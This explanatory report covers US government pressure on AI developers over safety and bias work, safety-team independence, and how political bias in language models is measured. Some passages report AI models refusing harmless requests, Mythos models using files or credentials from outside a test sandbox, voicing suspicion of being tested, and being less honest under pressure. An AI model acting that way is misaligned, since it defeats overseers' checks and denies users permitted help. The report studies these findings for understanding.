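# Government pressure on AI developers over safety and bias work, and the independence of safety teams

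## What do AI safety and bias teams do, and how can a government reach them?

Safety teams are the staff inside AI companies who study, test and limit the harm that the companies' models could do. Those models are mostly large language models: programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then write, code or carry out tasks for a user. Often the same staff test a model for bias, a word with two meanings in this field. It can mean worse or demeaning treatment of people by race, sex or another group trait, and it can mean a tendency to favour one political side. Since 2025 national governments, above all the United States, have pressed developers over this work. US officials have called some of it ideological, and a dispute over military use between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went to federal court in 2026. (The Pentagon is the US Department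 of Defense, whose official style since September 2025 has been the Department of War.)

### From training to sale

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic guards Claude, and neither side in the case disputed that description. It lists three layers of protection: training that makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably, safeguards that watch for harmful use in real time and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy, which is a set of contract terms that bar customers from certain uses. Testing accompanies all three.

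In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with looser limits for vetted customers. According to the *System Card* (2026), the test report published with both versions, Anthropic first trained the underlying model on web text, other datasets and text generated by other models. This gives a model abilities but no settled way of behaving. Alignment is the training and testing meant to make it act on the intentions and values its developer has set, which Anthropic writes down in a document it calls a constitution.

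One technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training rewards those that come closer to traits the staff have chosen. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of these traits, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Safety staff help make these choices. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's Safeguards team discusses with the training staff what Claude should and should not do, and works with them to adjust the reward scoring when tests find a fault.

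Before release, the staff check whether the model follows the usage policy on topics such as child exploitation, and how much it would help someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some of this work is red teaming, or simulated attack, in which testers pose as hostile users and try to get the model to break its rules, or hide instructions in material it will read. Other tests look for misbehaviour by the model itself. For Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of which could be solved only by breaking out. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Outsiders, including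 the British government's AI Security Institute, also tested the model before release. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often produced text expressing suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Staff use the system prompt to patch some faults that remain after training. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives a model before the user writes anything. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic rated 60% of Fable 5.1's responses appropriate without a system prompt and 94% with the one it uses on its own website. The 34-point gap is larger than the margins of error, which are 14 and 7 points. A system prompt is ordinary text, so changing it takes no retraining, which is as useful to anyone else who wants the model to behave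 differently as it is to a safety team.

Once customers are using the model, the work shifts to monitoring. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are models that scan conversations for particular kinds of misuse. They can add instructions mid-conversation, stop a reply or lead to an account being closed. They also block some legitimate work, so a customer who complains that safety limits are too tight may be right. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's classifiers would block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution". Two months later, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks with version 5.2 and said the new safeguards were just as robust.

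Monitoring works differently on Claude Gov, the version for national security work. It cannot intervene and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described that policy as a purely contractual limit, since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. After delivery, the developer's only protections are therefore the model's training and a contract that the customer can ask to renegotiate.

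### Two meanings of "bias"

A bias evaluation can look for either fault, but the tests are quite different. To test for group bias, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history and differed only in name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. Across 24,024 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes for only the White-named candidate 953 times and for only the Black-named candidate 443 times, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with human recruiters at large US firms had found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

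A model can be politically slanted without harming a job applicant or anyone else. By Anthropic's standard, a model leans if, when asked to argue for the Democrats' health policy and then for the Republicans', it writes three detailed paragraphs for one and a few bullet points for the other. The idea also has support outside companies with a product to defend. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, likewise defines the fault as unequal handling of matching topics from opposing sides.

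A repair for group bias can look like slant. Of the thirteen later models that Gao and colleagues tested, nine favoured the Black-named candidates, by up to 3.01 points, though the evidence was weak for two of them. The other four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. A civil-rights lawyer might see these results as group bias that has changed direction, while an official looking for progressive ideology might see them as evidence of it. Gao and colleagues suspect that alignment training overcorrected and that the effect has since been fading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, shows no gap on race or sex. They did not test that explanation, and they had only one earlier model for comparison. The direction may also depend on the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites several audits in which models favoured women, but also one in which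 ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of the job advertisements.

The overlap is clearer on questions of fact. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 16,000 questions, half of which have a correct answer that treats two groups differently. For example, US law allows a synagogue hiring an executive director to restrict its search to Reform Jews. The main score is the share of questions in that half on which a model picks the right group, so guessing earns about a third. Two models from 2024 that scored almost perfectly on standard fairness tests rarely got above three quarters. When the researchers instructed three of the larger models to be unbiased, a common and easy fix, scores fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in some occupation would now answer that neither sex was.

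That may be a shortcut, though to a sceptical reader it looks like ideology overriding fact. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) presents evidence that models can often identify the relevant difference but default to the simpler rule of treating everyone alike, and that they do better when they determine whether the groups differ before deciding what is fair.

A developer that wants to look neutral might train a model to disregard race and sex altogether. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, argue that this choice also harms some people, and they cite research in which models gave better medical diagnoses for white men than for women and non-white men. In their view, no neutral default exists. Gao and colleagues argue that in hiring, a tilt in either direction fails the requirement of equal treatment. The two positions are compatible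 because diagnosis and hiring are different tasks, but somebody has to decide which approach suits which cases. That decision depends partly on values, so more testing alone cannot settle it.

### What makes a safety team independent

A safety team is independent if it can choose its questions, report its findings and delay a release without reprisal from managers or a government. Its independence depends on its reporting line, its budget, its power to delay a release, its freedom to publish and its protection from reprisal. A team can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

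A team's reporting line determines who hears its bad news first. Banks and listed companies have long had internal auditors who report to the board instead of to the executives whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how AI developers could do the same. Auditors would check a safety team's work, not replace it, but the same principle applies to the safety team's own reporting line. Reporting to the board does not guarantee much, though. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) describes staying independent of senior management as a constant struggle for auditors everywhere. By late 2025, few developers had even this structure on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers, and seven got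 zero for internal audit. Those scores measure what companies put in writing, so actual practice could be better or worse.

The most common complaint is about budget. Nearly every study in the review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that companies support responsible-AI work, a broader field that includes bias testing, less than they support building and shipping products. Studies also repeatedly report understaffing, which leads to burnout, and startups do worse than large firms. A team that can choose its own questions but has no staff to work on them is not independent in practice.

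A team may also have the power to delay or stop a release. Practitioners at a workshop described in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) stressed the importance of being able to veto a system before anyone discusses how to make it fairer, but few seem to have had such power. The ethics staff interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) depended on personal influence in companies that put product metrics first.

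A team is free to publish if it can release results that management would prefer to keep quiet. This freedom is harder to judge from outside, because a system card is the company's document. System cards do include some unflattering findings, such as Anthropic's report that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models. But readers cannot know whether staff were prevented from including others.

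Protection from reprisal matters most to the individual. Staff who press ethical concerns often do so at high personal risk, according to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, and the risk may be greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. One practical measure is whether the office that receives whistleblowers' reports needs management's approval to investigate, or can open a case against senior managers by itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked companies about this in the questionnaire behind its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

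A team can lose any of these because of managers, competition or a government. Managers control promotions and launch dates. A rival's release shortens the time for testing, and Gomez and colleagues note that competition can speed up deployment and reduce safety investment.

### The means of pressure

A government that wants a developer to change its safety or bias work has six main ways to go about it:

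- Buying power: an agency makes a contract depend on its own terms, such as a clause allowing "any lawful use" of a model whatever the developer's usage policy says.
- Investigation: a regulator, prosecutor or legislature demands documents and testimony about how a company trains and tests its models.
- Blacklisting: a government bars its agencies or contractors from using a company's products, in US defence law through a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems.
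- Regulation of outputs: a law or rule sets what a model must, or must not, tell its users.
- Control of research partnerships: a government decides which subjects its own laboratories and testing bodies will study with a developer.
- Public denunciation: officials attack a company or its models in public, as in the Trump administration's campaign against what it calls "woke AI", which Fortune (2025) reported.

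Most of these are ordinary powers with ordinary uses. Even when it ruled against the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes. All six powers usually put pressure on the company rather than directly on its safety team. Managers then decide whether to loosen a limit, drop a test or resist, and they may act before any official has asked. An outsider who notices that a bias evaluation has disappeared from a system card cannot tell from that alone whether the cause was a government, a competitor or a budget cut.

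## Why do US officials call safety and bias work ideological?

US officials who call this work ideological may be making any of three charges. The first is that staff who correct models for group bias build progressive views into them. The second is that companies exaggerate the risk of catastrophe to win regulation that hurts their rivals. The third is that the outside organisations that test models belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with its own views about AI. Evidence for one charge may not support the others, but officials often conflate them. The Biden administration had made that easy by putting equity and catastrophic risk into the same policy.

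### The Biden order and the Gemini images

*Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) set eight principles for federal AI policy. One called for testing AI systems before use, with particular attention to biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Another tied AI policy to the administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". Under that principle, Biden promised not to tolerate AI that disadvantaged people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice", and said he would build on earlier steps, including his order on racial equity.

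The order's definition of red-teaming combined the two aims, covering "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse. Under that definition, checking a model for racial insults and checking whether it would help with a nerve agent were both red-teaming. Critics are therefore right that the federal government had a social aim for AI and pursued it in the name of safety. But the passage on equity also referred to "unlawful discrimination" and to making AI comply with federal law, which protects people of every race. None of the order's eight principles prescribed a political position for a model's answers.

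Four months later, Google gave critics a much more vivid example. Its Gemini chatbot's new image generator produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and seemed to refuse to draw white people, Gizmodo (2024) reported. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the images often played down white people or left them out. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February 2024, about three weeks after the launch.

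The next day Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because it has users all over the world and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning made no exception for requests where a range would plainly be wrong, such as those for a particular historical setting, so the feature produced false history. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

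Raghavan was defending his employer, but he conceded the critics' main factual point, that Google had deliberately adjusted who appeared in the pictures. He denied that Google had wanted inaccurate images or had meant to refuse to depict any group. A critic can accept the denial and still object that staff who worry mostly about one kind of offence will be slow to notice the opposite kind. The objection is plausible, but Raghavan's account contains no evidence about what the staff believed or which tests they ran before the launch.

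That same month, Elon Musk posted a meme that labelled Gemini and OpenAI "racist" and "woke". Musk runs xAI, a competing AI company.

### New wording in Washington

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. Within days he signed a replacement, published on 31 January (Federal Register, 2025). Trump wrote that, to keep its lead, the United States must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order does not define ideological bias; the only term it defines is artificial intelligence.

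The order required White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days. The order placed no duty on companies. Without a definition, officials had to decide for themselves which projects counted as ideological.

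The bodies under review included the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The institute tested powerful models and worked with a consortium of outside organisations. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and nobody from the institute was in the American delegation. Staff feared deep cuts, though Fortune (2025) noted that such cuts would be inconsistent with the views of the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's scientists and AI work at his confirmation hearing.

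In March the institute's partners received a new version of their research agreement, according to a WIRED report that appears in full in EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and now asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It had also dropped the development of tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from, and it asked one working group for testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

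One researcher, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal, told WIRED that models that discriminate by income or other traits might now go unchecked. Stella Biderman, head of Eleuther, a nonprofit that works with the institute, said the changes came "pretty much" straight from the White House. She was not surprised that the institute had needed to rewrite its plan to survive. WIRED could not establish whether the White House had set the new agenda, or whether the wording would change most of the researchers' work.

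In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The word "safety" was also dropped from the consortium's name in May 2026. But CAISI remained the federal body responsible for evaluating the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. NIST expected much of the consortium's earlier work to continue, with more emphasis on measurement, investment and "economically beneficial adoption". Of the six new task groups that FedScoop listed, one covers chemical and biological security. Another is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, according to ANSI (2026), the body that coordinates American technical standards. So bias research was still part of the programme a year after "AI fairness" disappeared from the agreement, though it is hard to tell from the group's title which kinds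 of bias it will study.

FedScoop reported that the consortium's change of scope followed a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems. The framework is voluntary, so the revision would not release any company from a legal duty. It would matter more inside companies, where staff can cite the framework when they ask for money to run a bias evaluation.

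The same plan recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks and fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems. In this plan, its main policy document, the White House objected to the social part of Biden's agenda but kept much of the part about catastrophic risks. Its officials made this distinction less carefully in their public statements.

### The House letters

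Congress began looking for ideology in AI before Trump took office. The House Judiciary Committee's list of publications, *Reports*, includes a December 2024 report titled *The Federal Government's Attempt to Control Artificial Intelligence to Suppress Free Speech*. On 13 March 2025, the committee's Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

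These demands were letters, although Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* called them subpoenas. The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters* marks subpoenas as such, including one that Jordan had sent to Alphabet a week earlier, and none of the sixteen items has that mark. The companies could have declined to answer, although Jordan could then have issued subpoenas, which carry legal force.

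Jordan asked AI companies for all documents and communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. He wanted to know whether officials had "coerced or colluded with" the companies. The request went back five years and covered communications about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", Engadget reported. Limiting these is a bias team's ordinary work, so a company that answered in full would have had to search its bias team's correspondence with the government.

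Little of what Jordan collected has become public. The committee's list of reports, which runs to July 2026, includes none on the companies' answers, though the committee may hold unpublished documents. Its later demands to AI companies were about a different subject. In November 2025 Jordan subpoenaed OpenAI over its dealings with foreign governments about their content rules, as Bloomberg's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reported. In March 2026 he reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that they had to give the committee their communications with foreign "censors". By then the companies had handed over thousands of documents about the European Commission, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

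The closest thing to confirmation of Jordan's suspicion concerns YouTube. In September 2025 a lawyer for Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, wrote to him that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed the company to remove posts about COVID-19 that did not break its rules. The lawyer also wrote that Alphabet had continued to make its policies independently (Brown, 2025). Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, replied that none of the twenty Alphabet employees who testified had described coercion. He suggested that Alphabet had written the letter to placate Trump. Within days of the letter, YouTube agreed to settle a lawsuit by Trump for $24.5 million.

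The two accounts conflict less than the letters imply. Officials can press a company repeatedly while its staff still feel they have a choice, and several of the answers Raskin quotes are versions of "not that I can recall". The dispute is about videos posted by users, and neither letter contains evidence that the Biden administration told an AI developer how its model should answer.

### The charge against bias work

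Anyone who tunes a model for fairness has to make a value judgement, which even defenders of the work such as Dunivin and colleagues accept. That is enough to support the argument that bias work imposes progressive views, even if Washington gave no hidden instruction. The Gemini images are also evidence of errors in the direction critics would predict, as is the tilt towards Black-named candidates that Gao and colleagues found in most newer models.

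Critics can also cite developers' own documents. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly credited Christopher Rufo with defining "woke" for the July 2025 order restricting which models agencies may buy. Rufo, a conservative activist known for his campaigns against diversity programmes, said he had also helped to identify such ideas in the "constitutions" of AI systems. This claim is easy to examine when a developer publishes its constitution, because anyone can read the text and point to the sentences they object to.

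This evidence counts against particular corrections but not against testing. The hiring test was itself a bias evaluation, and it found bias in both directions. A company that dropped such tests to avoid being called "woke" would lose its best way to detect the bias that officials complain about. Employers also need the results, because racial discrimination in hiring is illegal whichever group it hurts.

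The disagreement is over the purpose of a correction. Some developers adjust a model so that it treats two equally qualified applicants alike, and others adjust it so that its output shows a certain mix of people. Officials could demand equal treatment and object to the engineered mix without contradicting themselves. The January 2025 order does not distinguish between the two, so a bias team could not tell from it which kind of work was welcome.

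WIRED cited a 2021 study in which Twitter's recommendation algorithm was more likely to show users right-leaning perspectives. This weakens the assumption that technology companies' systems err only towards the left. The study cannot settle which way language models lean, because they work differently from recommendation algorithms.

### The charge of fear-mongering

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" in an essay. He urged AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's worries. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company "principally responsible for the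 state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting startups.

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or one firm in it, bends regulation to its own advantage. Safety rules can serve that purpose because much of the cost of complying is fixed, so a startup with ten employees may be unable to afford the lawyers, testers and paperwork that a large developer can. If the large developer can frighten legislators into passing such rules, it gains protection from competitors. Safety teams are involved because their test results are used to support the warnings.

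This worry is reasonable, and some of Anthropic's conduct fits it. The company spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times the previous quarter's total, according to Politico figures cited by Gizmodo. It later gave $20 million to a political action committee that supports restrictions on AI, as the conservative advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026) noted. It also hired Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on AI in the Biden administration, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised that administration.

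Sacks emphasized those hires in March 2026, when a 2024 video of Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm backs AI startups, circulated again. In the video, Andreessen said that Biden officials had planned to shut out startups and leave AI to two or three companies under tight federal control. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that Sacks replied "True" and added that the officials responsible for AI had gone to Anthropic as soon as the administration ended.

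The evidence for the alleged plan is Andreessen's own account of what officials told him, and he had money at stake. Biden's published policy supported competition. *Executive Order 14110* called for a marketplace in which small developers could thrive, and for action against dominant firms that used chips, computing power or data to disadvantage competitors. Officials may, however, say one thing in private and publish another. Anthropic's hires show that it valued these people's contacts or shared their outlook. To show capture, Sacks would need evidence that they had favoured the company while in office.

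Like Anthropic, other Silicon Valley firms were spending money on politics. They had put more than $100 million into new pro-AI political groups, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Gizmodo. Whether a rule protects large firms depends on who has to obey it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares the startups that Sacks worried about. A growing company might still struggle with different rules in every state. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had worked on the Action Plan, also supported the bill. He had opposed a stricter California bill in 2024 and changed his view of regulation partly because newer models impressed him.

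Sacks also argued that the warnings were wrong. In an August 2025 post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he wrote that "Doomer narratives" had predicted that one leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models were getting similar scores on performance tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. But he admitted that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

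Close competition is evidence against the forecast that one company will pull far ahead of the others, but it has much less bearing on most of what safety teams test. Five rival models could each help someone plan a biological attack, and competition might shorten the time each developer spends checking. Some findings are measurements of what models already do, such as Anthropic's sandbox tests of its Mythos models. Those tests do not show how often a model would break out in ordinary use, but anyone who doubts the results can ask for the tests to be repeated, and the company's commercial motives are a good reason to do so.

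*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the accusation and that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company. Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, after he had left office and shortly before the White House began asking companies to form safety teams. He said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That may be true, but it doesn't address Anthropic's motives.

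Sacks also combined this charge with the one about bias. 404 Media reported that in the October dispute he accused Anthropic of trying to "backdoor Woke AI". He thus applied the same label to staff who study biological weapons and staff who study hiring discrimination, although the argument about startups and fixed costs does not depend on anyone's views about race or sex.

### The charge about effective altruism

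Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how a person's money or career can do the most good. Many support work on global health. Others prioritize preventing disasters that could kill a large part of humanity, and they have funded a good deal of research on the dangers of AI.

In November 2025, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". His source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. Fortune (2025) reported that she traces much of their money to a few donors in the movement, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser,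 had linked effective altruism with the safety lobby during the October dispute, according to Nolan.

The argument also applies to the independence of the organisations that test models. An evaluator that takes no money from the company it examines may still share that company's assumptions, because the same donors fund the evaluator, the think tank that cites its results and the advocates who call for a law. Tallinn and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic. Staff move between these organisations too. Paul Christiano founded the nonprofit from which METR, a leading evaluator of AI models, later separated, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the federal AI Safety Institute. People with the same intellectual background are likely to choose similar questions and overlook similar things, as critics of bias teams say about progressives.

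Weiss-Blatt's figures do not show that this has distorted any test, because they cover groups that promote regulation, while evaluators measure what models do. A shared donor can explain why an evaluator studies whether models deceive their users rather than, say, how well they serve small businesses. But if someone else gets the same result with the same method, the донor's influence on the evaluator is not enough to dismiss it. People outside the movement do run such tests, including government staff at CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

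To support his wider claim that donors manufactured the public's distrust of AI, Sacks would have to show that people who encountered these groups' campaigns became more worried than people who did not. A list of grants cannot show that. People may also distrust AI for their own reasons, such as the threat to their jobs and privacy that Fortune (2025) mentioned in its account of his post.

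## Do AI models lean politically, and can neutrality be measured?

Most tests since 2024 have found that language models lean left on American political questions, so officials' complaints of slant have a factual basis. But the size of the lean, and sometimes its direction, depends on the test. In 2026 the same version of Grok, from Musk's xAI, came out right of centre on a political quiz but gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers when asked to write short replies. Nobody has yet shown that safety or bias staff cause the lean.

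### Political questionnaires

The oldest method is to give a model a quiz meant for people. With the Political Compass, for instance, a researcher asks the model how strongly it agrees with each of 62 propositions, repeats the quiz because answers vary from run to run, and plots the average on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. *How Chatbots became Political* reports that David Rozado, a machine-learning researcher, gave eleven such tests to 24 models, which tended to land left of centre and on the libertarian side. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues later asked 43 models about the 2024 presidential race and found that 76% preferred the Democrats. In July 2025 Promptfoo, a company that sells AI testing tools, had four models, including Grok 4, rate 2,500 political statements on a seven-point scale.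 All four landed left of centre, according to the company's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*.

Grok has moved the most politically. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions, and FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises the results. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had pushed more than half of the answers to the right, particularly those on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved left. Musk was complaining at the time that Grok was too "woke", so he evidently could not steer it at will. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes quizzes on seven chatbots, of which only Grok had shifted noticeably along with Washington's politics. In September, *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing* (2026), from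 the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reported one engineer's Political Compass results. Three versions of Grok scored at the centre or to the right, with Grok 4.3 furthest right, while most rival models scored on the left.

Quizzes are easy to repeat, but few people ask a chatbot how strongly it agrees with a slogan. A statement's wording can also affect the answer as much as its politics. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on propositions from Sweden's 2026 election, with positive scores for support and negative ones for opposition. Grok opposed a third legal gender (−0.46) and supported repealing the country's gender recognition law (+1.92), both conservative positions. The other five models, on average, supported both proposals (+0.83 and +0.79), which would be unusual for a voter on either side. A tendency to agree with any statement would produce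 that pattern, and on a quiz with more left-wing than right-wing statements, it would look like left-wing ideology.

### Ratings by users of both parties

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, with Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers for partisan slant, without telling them which models had written the answers. This produced 180,126 judgements, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). As university researchers, the three were not evaluating a model of their own.

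*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. This agreement is the study's most useful result, because conservative grievance cannot explain why Democrats saw the slant too. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. Models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

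One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model argued for abolition because execution leaves no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, a Google model acknowledged the lack of consensus and gave strong arguments from both sides. Readers found such answers less slanted and better.

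Perception is an imperfect measure, as Hall admits, because readers may see a correct answer as slanted or a false one as neutral. Surveys of this size are also too expensive to repeat with every new model.

### The same task from opposite sides

Developers prefer tests that they can run automatically after each update. Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, covers 150 topics and nine types of task, such as writing an essay, telling a funny story or summarising research. For each combination of topic and task, the model gets two prompts to do the same work in support of opposite positions, which makes 1,350 pairs.

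eWeek's *Anthropic* illustrates the idea with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The tester asks a model to argue that the act strengthens healthcare and, separately, that it weakens healthcare. Suppose the first answer is three paragraphs with statistics and examples, and the second is four bullet points with no evidence. A second model, the grader, receives both answers and instructions to compare such things as evidence and persuasiveness. It must then choose one of three options: (A) the first answer is better, (B) the second is better, or (C) they are similarly helpful.

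A language model picks its next word by giving each candidate a probability, and Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* uses the probability that the grader gives to C. If the grader gives A 75%, B 5% and C 20%, the pair fails because C is below the 50% threshold. If the developer retrains the model and the second answer then has added paragraphs and statistics too, C might rise to 80%, and the pair would pass. The final score is the percentage of pairs that pass, so a model that passes 1,283 of the 1,350 scores 95%.

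This score counts a pair with C at 51% the same as one with C at 99%. It also omits the direction of the failures, so the 67 failed pairs in this example could all favour the same party. A model that refuses both requests might pass because its answers are equally unhelpful, which is why Anthropic reports refusals separately. Anthropic also reports how often answers acknowledge the opposing view, but it averages the two answers in a pair, so that figure alone would not reveal a model that added caveats only to conservative arguments.

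The even-handedness scores were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic regarded the top four as similar. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%, while Grok 4 almost never refused.

Anthropic had an interest in a good result. As Fortune pointed out, it published the test while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". The company wrote the prompts and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. It also ran its own models with a system prompt recently updated to ask for even-handedness but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, which may have improved Claude's score relative to GPT-5's. However, Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions, and two rival models scored slightly higher than Claude.

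As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs pass, so two graders will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.55. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4. Llama 4 also had the lowest score in the comparison, so that score depends most on the choice of grader. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

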